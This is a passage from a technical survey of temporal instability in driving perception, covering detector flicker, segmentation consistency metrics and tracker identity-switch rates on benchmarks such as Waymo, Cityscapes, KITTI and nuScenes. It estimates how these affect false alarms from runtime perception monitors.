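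| CenterPoint | 73.7 | 80.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| PV-RCNN | 75.9 | 83.7 | 66.2 | 73.5 |
| VoxelNeXt | 77.8 | 84.8 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| DSVT | 78.8 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| TransFusion | 79.0 | 82.3 | 69.1 | 70.4 |

Pedestrians score lowest partly because they are small. Their position stability is about 75 percent, which for a box 0.8 metres wide means a sideways disagreement of 11 centimetres. Vehicles score about 86 percent, which for a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide means a disagreement of 14 centimetres sideways or 34 centimetres lengthwise. A lengthwise disagreement of 34 centimetres in half a second would make a parked car appear to move at about 0.7 metres per second, so a monitor that checks motion could register movement even though the detector detected the car throughout. Pedestrians also have low heading stability, between 58 and 79 percent.

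Stability falls with distance. For a detector that combines 16 successive lidar scans, the index was 95.5 within 30 metres, 90.6 from 30 to 50 metres and 83.2 beyond 50 metres. For another detector, CenterPoint, stability rose with the number of lidar points on an object and levelled off at about 125 points. A pedestrian 20 metres away already has fewer points than that, by the rough geometry given earlier.

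The confidence component gives a rough check on the earlier calculation of how often a score crosses the threshold. The component was 98.4 percent within 30 metres and 90.2 percent beyond 50. If the detector's scores span a range of 0.9 and vary independently with a normal distribution, these values correspond to standard deviations of about 0.013 and 0.08. An object averaging 0.55 with a threshold of 0.5 would then almost never drop out at close range, but would be missing from about a quarter of frames at long range. These estimates may overstate the noise, since a score can also change over half a second because the object came closer.

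The index doesn't convert into a number of disappearances. An average of 85 percent could come from a detector that loses 15 percent of pairs and is otherwise perfect, or from one that loses nothing but jitters everywhere. The index also weights losses by duration. Waymo has ten labelled frames a second, so each frame belongs to two pairs, one with the frame half a second earlier and one with the frame half a second later. A single five-frame miss therefore sets ten pairs to zero, as do five separate one-frame misses if no two are half a second apart.

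### How long a miss lasts

None of these measures gives the distribution of miss runs. Jha, Cui and colleagues measured it for benign driving in a simulator in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020). They drove a virtual car by hand through a model of San Francisco for ten minutes and ran YOLOv3, the detector in Baidu's Apollo driving software, on the images. They counted an object as missed if the IoU between the detected box and the true box was below 60 percent, and recorded how many consecutive frames each run of misses lasted, separately for pedestrians and vehicles.

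The run lengths followed an exponential distribution, so the share of runs longer than *t* frames is *e*^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average length. Most runs are short, but one in a hundred lasts more than 4.6 times the average. If the average were 5 frames, that would be more than 23 frames, or 1.5 seconds at 15 frames a second.

An exponential distribution is also memoryless. The expected remaining length of a miss is the same whether it has just begun or has already lasted ten frames. A long miss is therefore not a sign that the detector is about to recover the object, which matters for any rule that waits before raising an alarm.

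The long runs are the least certain part of the result. Even if the ten minutes contained 500 runs, only about five would lie beyond the 99th percentile. Real traffic also mixes easy and hard objects, which makes very long runs more common than a single exponential would predict. If half of all runs come from objects with an average run of 2 frames and half from objects with an average of 20, the overall average is 11. A single exponential with that average puts 1.1 percent of runs above 50 frames, while a mixture of two exponentials puts 4.1 percent there.

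The use of rendered images also limits the result. They lack much of the noise, glare and blur of real camera images, which may make misses rarer, but they also look different from the photographs such detectors usually train on, which may make misses more frequent. The 60 percent rule also counts badly placed boxes as misses, but a monitor that only checks whether a box exists would not flag them.

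Jha and colleagues measured the error in the centre's position, as a fraction of the object's size, for boxes that overlapped the true object at all. The errors were close to normally distributed. This distribution shows how large the errors are but not how fast they change. A box that stays 5 pixels off for a minute and a box that jumps by 5 pixels in every frame can produce the same spread of errors, but only the jumping box would look like implausible motion.

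No study in this section reports miss-run lengths for KITTI or nuScenes. Zhang and Wang used KITTI cars, and Tung and colleagues included two KITTI sequences, but both counted status changes and did not record how long each gap lasted. Anyone with a detector's output on KITTI's training videos could compute the distribution of miss-run lengths from the labels. The nuScenes labels are sparser and would need interpolation first.

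### Whether accuracy predicts stability

Several of these teams conclude that accuracy and stability are largely unrelated. Zhang and Wang found relatively low correlations between accuracy and all three of their stability errors, and Wang and colleagues found "no evident correlation" between accuracy and their stability index.

The published Waymo scores don't support that second conclusion. Across the eleven detectors, the correlation between accuracy and the index is 0.83 for vehicles, 0.90 for pedestrians and 0.85 for cyclists. Without TransFusion, the only one that also uses camera images, the correlation for vehicles is 0.96. The index also has a correlation of 0.95 with MOTA across the ten detectors that have both scores, although Wang and colleagues see no clear correlation there. They base their argument on individual exceptions, such as CenterPoint, which is more accurate than SECOND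 but less stable on vehicles. These exceptions show that accuracy doesn't determine stability, but the overall relation is still strong, although eleven detectors, several of them close relatives, are a small sample.

The scoring partly explains this relation. An object with no matching detection gets an index of zero even if the detector misses it at both moments, so a detector that finds more objects tends to score higher on stability. The results differ when the measure leaves out objects that the detector never finds. In *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) used such a measure on general video, linking each detector's own boxes into tracks and counting the gaps, without labels. The most accurate detector, DRN, had more gaps than the least accurate, SSD. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared SSD with the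 more accurate RetinaNet, which they attributed to RetinaNet finding difficult objects intermittently while SSD misses them altogether.

Chen and colleagues' way of counting is more relevant to false alarms, because a monitor can't react to an object that never appears in the detector's output. A manufacturer that switches to a more accurate detector might therefore get more alarms, since objects that the old detector never found would now appear intermittently. But objects that were already borderline should be detected more steadily, so the total number of alarms could rise or fall.

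Comparisons between detectors also depend on the confidence threshold. Tung and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 for four detectors and found Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN more accurate and more consistent than RetinaNet and SSD. But the same threshold may not be equally strict for every detector. In *BTQS*, Rosasco, Volta and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and the newer YOLO11 and RT-DETR on 13 million frames of surveillance video and counted the frames with at least one detected person.

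| Detector | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 80.7% | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| RT-DETR | 75.1% | 63.1% | 49.9% |
| RetinaNet | 75.6% | 60.0% | 35.1% |
| YOLO11 | 62.5% | 53.2% | 32.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 removes about 9 percent of the frames in which Faster R-CNN detects a person and more than 40 percent of those in which RetinaNet does. RetinaNet evidently has many more detections with scores between those values, so more of its objects are probably borderline at a threshold of 0.7. That could explain some of the difference in consistency that Tung and colleagues found. Rosasco and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each detector before comparing them. YOLO11 leads their final ranking, but the ranking combines agreement among the detectors with computing requirements, so on its own it is weak evidence about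 flicker.

The study by Shankar and colleagues comes closest to separating the two properties for image classifiers. Accuracy on the worst nearby frame rose roughly in line with ordinary accuracy. A standard network with 67.5 percent accuracy failed on a nearby frame for about 22 percent of the frames it classified correctly. Further training on video frames raised accuracy to 80.8 percent but reduced the failure rate only to about 19 percent. For CLIP, a much larger model trained on 400 million captioned images, the rate was 6 percent.

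### Models that use several frames

Giving a detector earlier frames along with the current one has mostly produced modest measured reductions in flicker, and their size depends on how the network uses the earlier frames.

Chen and colleagues compared three such detectors with the single-frame versions they were built from. TSSD, which blends the internal image features of successive frames, improved on its single-frame version, SSD, in every measure. The score for missing frames within tracks, which is logarithmic, fell from 0.320 to 0.257. This corresponds to a drop from roughly 3.4 to 2.3 percent of frames missing, or about a third. The other two, TRN and TDRN, pass forward only information about where to look for objects. TRN was slightly steadier than its single-frame version, but TDRN was no steadier overall.

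Wang and colleagues merged up to four successive lidar scans from Waymo into one input. For vehicles, this raised CenterPoint's index from 80.5 to 81.7 and PV-RCNN's from 85.2 to 87.5. Pedestrian gains were larger, at 3.3 and 5.2 points, perhaps because a single scan captures few points on a pedestrian and extra scans add more.

A change in training raised CenterPoint's vehicle index more, from 80.5 to 86.0, without adding any frames at run time. Wang and colleagues trained the network on pairs of frames and penalized it when its errors on the same object differed between them. The index still reached 85.4 when both frames in a pair were the same scan, randomly flipped, rotated or rescaled, so most of the gain didn't require frames from different times. This suggests that much of CenterPoint's instability is oversensitivity to small changes in the input, which fits the earlier explanation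 that scores drift across a threshold.

The training has limits. In the version with the steadiest vehicle detection, pedestrian accuracy fell from 69.5 to 67.8, even though the pedestrian index rose by nearly five points. DSVT, which was steadier before the training, gained only 0.9 points on vehicles.

All of these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and none includes camera-only detectors that combine several camera views into a bird's-eye map, a common approach on nuScenes. These detectors infer distance from images, which probably makes their position estimates harder to keep steady. The pedestrian at 50 metres in the earlier example is 36 pixels tall. If a network judged distance by apparent height alone, an error of one pixel would change that pedestrian's estimated distance by about 1.4 metres, more than ten times the sideways disagreement calculated above for pedestrians on Waymo.

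## How unstable segmentation is, as measured

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of an image. A segmentation network can lose part of an object, whereas a detector either reports the object or misses it. The edge between road and pavement may shift by a pixel or two in every frame. The label on a patch of a truck's side may change to "building" and back, and a distant cyclist only a few dozen pixels in size may disappear from the output entirely.

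The network computes a score for each class at each pixel and outputs the class with the highest score. When the top two scores are nearly equal, a small change in either can switch the pixel's class. Images in Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of German street scenes, have 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, so the network classifies 2.1 million pixels per image.

### Comparing each map with the one before

Few driving videos have labels for every frame. Varghese, Bayzidi and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Temporal Consistency Metric for Video Segmentation in Highly-Automated Driving*, therefore proposed a stability score that needs no labels. It has four steps:

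1. The network segments two consecutive frames, which gives a previous map and a current map, *y*ₜ.
2. An optical flow algorithm compares the two images and estimates how far each pixel has moved.
3. The software shifts (warps) the previous map by these movements, which gives the map to expect in the current frame, *ŷ*ₜ.
4. For each class, it computes the IoU of the two maps, counted in pixels. The average over all classes is the mean IoU (mIoU).

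The temporal consistency of one frame is TCₜ = mIoU(*y*ₜ, *ŷ*ₜ). The score for a video of *T* frames is the average over all consecutive pairs,

mTC = (TC₂ + TC₃ + … + TC_T) / (*T* − 1).

In the invented example below, a four-pixel car moves one pixel to the right while the camera stands still. Dots are road and C is car.

| Row | Previous map | Expected map, ideal warp | Expected map, realistic warp | Current map, one pixel wrong |
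|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | · · · · · · | · · · · · · | · · · · · · | · · · · · · |
| 2 | · C C · · · | · · C C · · | · C C C · · | · · C · · · |
| 3 | · C C · · · | · · C C · · | · C C C · · | · · C C · · |
| 4 | · · · · · · | · · · · · · | · · · · · · | · · · · · · |

With the ideal warp, the expected map and the faulty current map agree on 3 of 4 car pixels (0.75) and 20 of 21 road pixels (0.95), so the consistency is 0.85.

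The realistic warp contains an error that the network did not cause. The car has just uncovered two pixels of road that the previous image doesn't show, so the flow algorithm can't match them to anything. If it treats them as stationary, the warp copies the old label "car" into them. A correct current map then scores 4/6 for car and 18/20 for road, an average of 0.78, which is lower than the faulty map's score with the ideal warp.

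Flow errors lower IoU most for thin objects. If the flow is off by one pixel, a pole four pixels wide has an IoU of 3/5, or 0.6, while a road 800 pixels wide stays above 0.99. The average weights both classes equally.

### How far the score depends on the flow

Varghese and colleagues scored five networks on three Cityscapes videos and on 101 frames of CamVid, an older street dataset. They repeated the calculation with four optical flow algorithms. The table gives the scores in percent for the algorithm they adopted and the range across all four.

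| Network | Cityscapes | Range | CamVid | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 72 | 72–74 | 71 | 62–71 |
| ERFNet | 67 | 67–72 | 88 | 72–88 |
| DeepLab v3+ | 73 | 73–77 | 81 | 66–81 |
| ResNet38 | 76 | 76–83 | 88 | 74–88 |
| HRNetv2 | 78 | 78–83 | 76 | 64–76 |

They conclude that the metric is "fairly independent" of the flow algorithm. That is defensible for Cityscapes, but on CamVid the choice of algorithm changes the score by 9 to 16 points with no change in the network's output. The algorithm they adopted, which reproduced the images most accurately, gave the lowest or joint lowest score for every network on Cityscapes and the highest for every network on CamVid, so no fixed correction could remove the error.

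Zhang, Borse and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual Consistency in Video Segmentation*, tested the flow-based score directly on label maps known to be right. They used MIT DriveSeg, a driving video with every frame labeled by hand. The score should have been close to 1, but it averaged 0.868, with a standard deviation of 0.063 over time. Small inconsistencies in the labels may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it, because the same labels scored 0.985 on a more forgiving measure, which matches each pixel to the most similar-looking one in the next frame.

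The figure of 0.868 means that a network that makes no mistakes can score in the high eighties. It isn't a universal ceiling, since two networks reached 88 percent on CamVid.

Leaving out the pixels that the flow algorithm can't match would remove part of this error. *Learning Blind Video Temporal Consistency* (2018), which measures color flicker in processed video, masks out occluded pixels. The formula of Varghese and colleagues has no mask. In the grid example, masking the two uncovered pixels would raise the correct map's score from 0.78 to 1. But the mask would also hide real errors in newly uncovered areas, such as where a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

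Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *MCDS-VSS* (2024), for example, uses another flow algorithm and a subset of 100 Cityscapes sequences.

### Scores from labelled video

If every frame is labelled, an evaluator can measure consistency without optical flow. The video consistency score, VCₙ, is calculated over windows of *n* consecutive frames. Among the pixels whose true class stays the same throughout a window, it is the share whose predicted class also stays the same, averaged over all windows. If 1,000 pixels are road for eight frames and the network labels 50 of them as pavement in one frame, VC₈ for that window is 0.95.

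The score measures whether a pixel's label stays the same, not whether it is correct, so a road pixel that the network labels "building" in all eight frames counts as stable. A pixel whose label changes once also counts the same as one whose label changes in every frame.

Researchers usually report VC₈ and VC₁₆ on VSPW, a set of 3,536 short videos labelled at 15 frames a second. Miao, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *VSPW*, collected the videos from 231 kinds of scene, most of them unrelated to driving. They estimate that labelling one frame by hand takes 10 to 15 minutes, so labelling one hour of video would take 9,000 to 13,500 hours. They had people label one frame per second, used software to fill in the rest, and had people correct the result.

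One network in *General and Task-Oriented Video Segmentation* (2024) scored 90.5 percent over 8 frames and 86.4 percent over 16. So 9.5 percent of the stable pixels changed class at least once within about half a second, and 13.6 percent within a second. If every pixel were equally likely to flip at any time, the 8-frame score would imply a 16-frame score of about 81 percent. The actual score is higher, which suggests the same pixels flip repeatedly while most never do. The network's mIoU against the true labels was only 44.5 percent, so high consistency is weak evidence of accuracy.

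### Driving video in 2026

Two papers from February 2026 measure segmentation flicker on driving datasets. One of them, *Spatio-Temporal Attention for Consistent Video Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving* (Varghese, Roß and colleagues, 2026), applies the flow-based metric to newer networks and compares versions that process each frame separately with versions that also use internal features from the two previous frames.

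| Network | Cityscapes, 1 frame | Cityscapes, 3 frames | BDD100K, 1 frame | BDD100K, 3 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer, small | 75.7 | 77.1 | 71.4 | 80.6 |
| SegFormer, large | 76.1 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 88.3 |
| UMixFormer, small | 80.9 | 81.4 | 74.6 | 77.4 |
| UMixFormer, large | 82.1 | 84.7 | 86.5 | 89.6 |

The earlier frames help every network, though usually by only a few points. The large single-frame networks are much less accurate on BDD100K than on Cityscapes (mIoU of about 60 percent against more than 80), yet their consistency scores are higher on BDD100K. This is probably because BDD100K's videos have 30 frames a second and those of Cityscapes have 17, so objects move less between BDD100K frames, which leaves less uncovered background and makes the flow easier to estimate. If frame rate is the reason, a faster camera would raise the consistency score even if the network flickered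 just as often per frame.

The other paper, *Time2General* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), tests networks on streets and weather absent from their training data. It trains them on the driving dataset KITTI-360 and tests them on Cityscapes clips, both clean and with artificial weather. The table gives the 8-frame video consistency in percent for the paper's own network, two networks that process single frames (REIN and FADA) and one that processes several (SSP).

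| Network | Clean | Fog | Frost | Snow | Spatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time2General | 88.9 | 80.4 | 41.3 | 83.3 | 85.1 |
| REIN | 87.0 | 58.8 | 37.9 | 79.1 | 80.6 |
| FADA | 74.7 | 53.1 | 37.7 | 74.0 | 73.4 |
| SSP | 87.6 | 53.2 | 19.9 | 32.6 | 35.1 |

For the best network, about 11 percent of the pixels compared on clean video were unstable within 0.4 seconds. The figure for a whole image may be higher. Cityscapes labels only one frame in each 30-frame clip, so the score covers only pixels whose brightness barely changes after the labelled frame. In video from a moving car, those pixels are probably mostly sky and smooth road, where a network's predictions should be most consistent.

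In simulated frost, all four networks were unstable at more than half of the pixels. Real frost would probably cause less instability because it stays in place on a lens or windscreen. If the software drew a new pattern for each frame, the changing pattern caused some of the instability. The ranking is still informative, because SSP was as steady as the others in clear conditions but far less steady in snow. A monitor tuned on clear-weather footage could therefore start raising alarms constantly when the weather changes, and the clear-weather score wouldn't predict which networks would have this problem.

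Training against inconsistency helps a good deal, as it did with the detectors of Wang and colleagues. During training, *Time2General* penalizes changes in the predicted class probabilities at pixels whose true class stays the same. Adding this penalty to REIN raised consistency on CamVid from 84.0 to 93.8 percent, which cut the unstable share from 16 to 6 percent. Accuracy also rose, so the network didn't become steadier merely by repeating its mistakes.

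### The score as an on-board warning

Varghese and colleagues (2020) propose running the metric in the car alongside the perception software, to warn of sudden instability from network failures rather than attacks. Their evidence for that use is encouraging, since consistency and accuracy correlated frame by frame at between 0.54 and 0.97. On Cityscapes, however, they measured accuracy as agreement with HRNetv2, because the videos have no labels. The flow algorithm they adopted took 3.7 seconds per pair of frames and the fastest one took 0.36 seconds, both too slow for a camera that delivers a new image every 0.06 seconds (17 frames a second). Newer hardware would narrow that gap.

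Related checks have worked well against attacks in the laboratory. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) warps previous images onto the current frame and compares the network's outputs for the warped and real images. This separated attacked frames from clean ones perfectly in every segmentation test it lists. But the attacks replaced the entire segmentation map, for example with 19 stripes of different classes or with the text "ICCV 2019". Ordinary flicker doesn't look like that, so the result doesn't show how well such a check would recognize an attack on a single object.

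Suppose an image contains ten classes, each with an IoU of 0.78, and only one pedestrian in the "person" class. If the pedestrian vanishes from the map, the IoU for "person" falls to zero and the consistency falls from 0.78 to 0.70. The drop is the same whether an attacker hid the pedestrian, the scores of two classes swapped order or the pedestrian walked behind a van. If other pedestrians cover 20,000 pixels of the image, losing one who covers about 430 pixels (the earlier example at 50 metres) lowers the consistency by only about 0.002, so an attack that hid that person would be hard to notice from this measure.

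The observer can't use duration to tell an attack from ordinary flicker either, because it compares only neighbouring frames. If an attack hides the pedestrian for ten seconds, the score dips once at the start and once at the end. Flicker that removes the pedestrian for a single frame also causes two dips.

The threshold determines how often ordinary flicker raises an alarm. The strictest rule would raise one whenever any pixel changes class unexpectedly. With 2.1 million independent pixels and 17 frames a second, it would stay below one alarm a minute only if each pixel flipped less than once in two billion frames. The VSPW result above implies that pixels flip in at least 1.4 percent of frame-to-frame steps, or about 28,000 pixels per step in an image of this size, so this rule would raise alarms constantly.

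A rule could ignore the edges of each region, where shimmer is common. To compute its label flip rate, *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for artificially generated driving video, trims the border of every region and then counts the pixels that change class. But trimming three pixels from each side would erase the pedestrian in the earlier example, who is six pixels wide at 100 metres.

The remaining option is to set a threshold on the whole frame's score. The table shows how many frames per minute would fall below it at 10 frames per second, assuming normally distributed scores. The first column of results uses the DriveSeg labels. The second assumes a network with HRNetv2's Cityscapes average of 0.78 and the same standard deviation as the labels.

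| Threshold | Correct labels (average 0.868) | Network (average 0.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 84 | 375 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 61 |
| 0.60 | under 0.01 | 1.3 |

At a threshold of 0.70, the monitor would detect the loss of the lone pedestrian about half the time but would also flag about one benign frame a second. At 0.60, it would flag about one benign frame a minute but miss the loss about 19 times out of 20. Low scores probably cluster, so there would be fewer alarm events than flagged frames.

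## How often trackers switch identities and break tracks

Trackers bridge many missed detections, but the output they pass to a monitor still contains broken tracks (fragmentations) and identity switches. Benchmarks count both, and dividing a count by the length of the video gives an hourly rate. For identity switches, these rates range from about 16 to about 17,500 an hour, depending on the tracker, the dataset and the counting rules.

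### How an object loses its number

In the ten-frame example, tracker B deleted the car's track during a run of missed detections and gave the car a new number when it returned. Some trackers use a score as well as a fixed time limit to decide when to delete a track. The tracker in *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) lowers a track's score exponentially while no box matches it, and deletes the track when the score falls below a threshold or after a fixed number of misses in a row. If the score halved at every miss and the threshold were 0.1, a track with a score of 0.9 would survive three misses, but a track with a score of 0.3 would survive only one. Borderline objects, which flicker most, would therefore lose their tracks soonest.

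Two objects can also swap identity numbers without any missed detection. Suppose two pedestrians are one metre apart along the pavement, walking towards each other at 1.4 metres per second on parallel lines half a metre apart. By the next frame, half a second later, each has walked 0.7 metres and passed the other. If the tracker has no velocity estimates yet, each track's last position is 0.58 metres from the other person's new box and 0.70 metres from the correct one. Matching by distance then swaps the numbers, which counts as two switches. At 10 frames a second, each person moves only 0.14 metres between frames, so the correct box is always nearer.

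A third cause is the matching gate, the maximum distance at which a tracker will accept a match. A box outside the gate starts a new track, even if it belongs to the same object. Klemp, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *A2RL Vmax*, isolated this effect using recordings from an autonomous car race in Abu Dhabi. They ruled out detector error by giving a standard tracker, AB3DMOT, the true boxes instead of a detector's output. Widening the gate from 2 to 8 metres reduced switches from 260 to 83 and fragmentations from 336 to 291.

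Klemp and colleagues attribute the remaining events to fast corners, where the recording car's rotation makes distant cars appear to move too abruptly for the Kalman filter to follow. Objects within 80 metres made up 53.5 percent of the labels but only 32 of the 83 switches. Widening the gate carried little risk on the racetrack, because about two-thirds of the frames with other cars contained only one. On a busy street, an 8-metre gate would include cars in neighbouring lanes and make swaps more likely.

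Prediction errors can also exceed a 2-metre gate in ordinary driving. If a car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared, a constant-velocity prediction is wrong by ½ × 6 × *t*² metres after *t* seconds. The error is 0.03 metres after a tenth of a second and 0.75 metres after half a second, the interval between labelled frames in nuScenes. If the detector also misses the car in one labelled frame, the interval doubles to one second and the error grows to 3 metres.

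A changed class label can break a track, just as a displaced box can. In the tracker that Osterburg and colleagues use, the first matching stage compares boxes only with tracks of the same class. If the detector labels a van "truck" in one frame and "car" in the next, the van's box can't match its old track at that stage and may start a new one. Benchmarks probably undercount these events because they score each class separately. If the detector starts labeling a truck "car" and never changes back, the benchmark counts a missed truck and a false car, but no identity switch.

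### How long to keep an unmatched track

A longer memory lets a tracker bridge longer gaps, but it also leaves more stale tracks for objects that have gone. The table gives estimates of both effects at 10 frames a second. They assume that miss runs follow the exponential distribution Jha and colleagues found, with an average of 5 frames, that a hidden car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and that 20 objects a minute leave the sensors' view.

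| Track kept for | Miss runs that outlast it | Prediction error at the end | Stale tracks at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 67% | 0.06 m | 0.07 |
| 0.5 s | 37% | 0.4 m | 0.2 |
| 1 s | 14% | 1.5 m | 0.3 |
| 2 s | 2% | 6 m | 0.7 |

The second column makes a long memory look more useful than it is. After 2 seconds, the braking car is 6 metres from its predicted position, so a 2-metre gate would reject its box even though the track still exists. If the stale track picks up another car's box instead, the identity switch is harder to recognize because the track continues without a gap.

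An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows a similar trade-off on real data, though they didn't vary the retention time. When their tracker, RadarMOT, misses a detection, it looks for radar points inside the track's predicted box that move at the predicted speed. If it finds enough, it treats the object as still present and updates the track. On the TruckScenes validation set, this step reduced missed objects from 32,234 to 26,515 but raised identity switches from 5,157 to 6,378.

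Part of that increase is simply due to following more objects. As a share of all boxes matched to a labelled object, switches rose only from 13.2 to 14.2 percent. Stricter matching then reduced the count to 3,716, or 8.0 percent. The stricter rule compares a track and a box in both directions, using the cost

cost = *α* · *d*₁ / (*v*₁Δ*t*) + *β* · *d*₂ / (*v*₂Δ*t*) + *δ* · |*v*₁ − *v*₂| / max(*v*₁, *v*₂).

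Here *d*₁ is the distance between the track's predicted position and the new box, and *d*₂ is the distance between the track's previous position and the box projected back in time. The speeds of the track and the box are *v*₁ and *v*₂, Δ*t* is the time between frames, and *α*, *β* and *δ* are weights. Dividing by the distance travelled allows larger errors for fast objects, which a fixed gate in metres can't do.

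### KITTI: from 16 to almost 1,900 switches an hour

KITTI's test set has 11,095 frames at 10 frames a second, or 1,109.5 seconds (0.308 hours), according to *Online Multi-Object Tracking and Segmentation with GMPHD Filter and Mask-based Affinity Fusion* (2020). *Near-Online Multi-target Tracking with Aggregated Local Flow Descriptor* (2015) gives about 19,000 frames and 32 minutes for the training and test sets together, which is also about 10 frames a second.

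The benchmark's older results page, KITTI's *Object Tracking Evaluation 2012*, lists switches and fragmentations for cars. CasTrack, a lidar tracker, had 21 switches in 0.308 hours, or about 68 an hour. PermaTrack, a camera tracker, had 138, or about 448 an hour. The table gives hourly rates for these and other entries, calculated the same way. Its last column gives the share of cars that were mostly lost, meaning the tracker followed them for less than a fifth of their time in view.

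| Tracker | Switches | Fragmentations | Switches per hour | Fragmentations per hour | Mostly lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UG3DMOT | 5 | 330 | 16 | 1,071 | 5.4% |
| CasTrack | 21 | 107 | 68 | 347 | 4.0% |
| RobMOT | 25 | 71 | 81 | 230 | 10.2% |
| MCTrack | 28 | 53 | 91 | 172 | 8.0% |
| MCTrack, online version | 50 | 373 | 162 | 1,210 | 1.2% |
| CasTrack, another entry | 134 | 204 | 435 | 662 | 6.0% |
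| PermaTrack | 138 | 345 | 448 | 1,119 | 2.3% |
| S3MOT | 582 | 762 | 1,888 | 2,472 | 1.2% |

A tracker that rarely switches identities can still break tracks often. UG3DMOT almost always gives a returning car its old ID, but its tracks break more than a thousand times an hour. These breaks would rarely trigger a monitor that checks only for new IDs, but a monitor that checks for disappearances would report one every three or four seconds.

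MCTrack had 53 fragmentations in its offline version and 373 in its online version. An online tracker must output each frame's tracks immediately, as a car's software must. An offline tracker can wait for the whole video, fill gaps using frames from both sides and discard doubtful tracks, so the lower figure is a poor guide to tracking while driving. The offline version also lost more cars almost entirely, which suggests that it reduced fragmentations partly by dropping cars that the detector found only intermittently.

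RobMOT, which the results page labels as online, had only 71 fragmentations, but a tenth of the cars were mostly lost. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in detectors, where missing difficult objects altogether produced fewer gaps than detecting them occasionally. A manufacturer could reduce false alarms in the same way, but its system would then fail to track some real cars.

The lowest counts are also statistically uncertain. If switches are independent events, a count of 21 is compatible with a true rate between 42 and 104 an hour. Labelling errors also matter more when counts are this low. If annotators give one car two numbers, a tracker that follows the car correctly is counted as making a switch. Five such errors would explain about a quarter of CasTrack's switches but less than 1 percent of S3MOT's. KITTI corrected problems in its annotations in 2015, after counting almost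 completely hidden objects as misses.

These rates cover only cars at least 25 pixels tall in a forward-facing camera. A monitor that also covered pedestrians, cyclists and everything beside or behind the vehicle would receive more events.

### What the 2021 rule change did

The older page uses the rules from before February 2021, which counted a change of track number after a gap as a fragmentation but not as an identity switch. According to cvlibs, the current rules count it as a switch, whether the gap is in the tracker's output or in the labels. The labels can have a gap when a car passes behind a truck, so the new count includes number changes after real disappearances, which are not flicker.

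Another part of the change has the opposite effect and avoids some switches. When more than one track could match a labelled car, the scoring software now gives priority to the existing pairing.

MOTA, which subtracts switches, misses and false detections, fell from 91.92 to 91.33 percent for PermaTrack under the new rules, but only from 91.93 to 91.91 percent for CasTrack. If the test set has about three countable cars per frame, or 33,000 labelled boxes, those drops correspond to about 200 additional errors for PermaTrack and 7 for CasTrack. If all 200 were switches, PermaTrack's switch rate would rise from 448 to almost 1,100 an hour with no change in its output. That estimate is probably too high, since other changes to the scoring may have contributed to the drop.

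A monitor that treats every new track number as a new object would react to switches as the new definition counts them. The older counts are therefore too low to estimate how often it would raise an alarm, particularly with trackers that start a new track after each gap.

### nuScenes: several hundred an hour for most trackers

The nuScenes validation and test sets each have 150 clips of about 20 seconds, so each set lasts about 0.833 hours. A count of 242 switches is therefore about 290 an hour. The table gives test results from *FutrTrack* (Teye, Maoz and Rottmann, 2025) and from Käppeler and colleagues, whose comparison of camera trackers lists switches but not fragmentations.

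| Tracker | Sensors | Switches | Fragmentations | Switches per hour | Fragmentations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleTrack | lidar | 575 | 591 | 690 | 709 |
| LiDAR MOT-DETR | lidar | 404 | 528 | 485 | 634 |
| MCTrack | camera and lidar | 242 | 244 | 290 | 293 |
| Poly-MOT | camera and lidar | 292 | 297 | 350 | 356 |
| FutrTrack | camera and lidar | 447 | 523 | 536 | 628 |
| DualViewDistill | camera | 407 | – | 488 | – |
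| Sparse4Dv3 | camera | 699 | – | 839 | – |
| StreamPETR | camera | 1,037 | 712 | 1,244 | 854 |
| MUTR3D | camera | 6,018 | 2,749 | 7,222 | 3,299 |

Teye and colleagues list StreamPETR as using both cameras and lidar, but Käppeler and colleagues list it as camera-only and report the same switch count. The best camera tracker, DualViewDistill, has about as many switches as the lidar trackers, but it finds fewer objects (74 percent recall, compared with 79 percent for MCTrack), so it has fewer identities that could switch.

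Counts of identity switches on BDD100K would need to be divided by more hours, because its 200 validation clips of about 40 seconds each total 2.2 hours. Every 1,000 switches there correspond to 450 an hour.

Both the tracker and the detector affect how often identities switch. On the nuScenes validation set, boxes from one version of the detector FocalFormer3D led to 653 switches with a Kalman-filter tracker and 394 with FutrTrack, a query-based tracker that also uses camera and lidar features. Smoothing the boxes over time before tracking reduced FutrTrack's count to 340. With another detector, SparseFusion, the smoothed version had 547. Using later frames made little difference in a separate test by Teye and colleagues, where an offline smoother produced 376 switches and an online one 394. That gap is much smaller than the one between the two versions of MCTrack on KITTI.

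Even the Kalman filter's settings affect how often a tracker switches identities. The filter needs estimates of how noisy the detector's boxes are and how unpredictably each kind of object moves. Osterburg and colleagues tuned the motion noise separately for each class and aligned it with the object's direction of travel, because a car changes speed along its path more easily than it moves sideways. On the validation set, their version with the fewest switches had 190 (228 an hour), compared with 235 (282 an hour) for Poly-MOT, the tracker it builds on. They tuned and tested on the same clips, so the improvement may be smaller on new video.

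Their tests also showed that the filters severely underestimated their own errors, and tuning reduced this problem without eliminating it. A monitor that relies on those estimates can therefore raise far more false alarms than expected. For example, if a monitor flagged every box more than three estimated standard deviations from its prediction, and the true standard deviation were three times the estimate, it would flag 32 percent of ordinary boxes instead of 0.3 percent.

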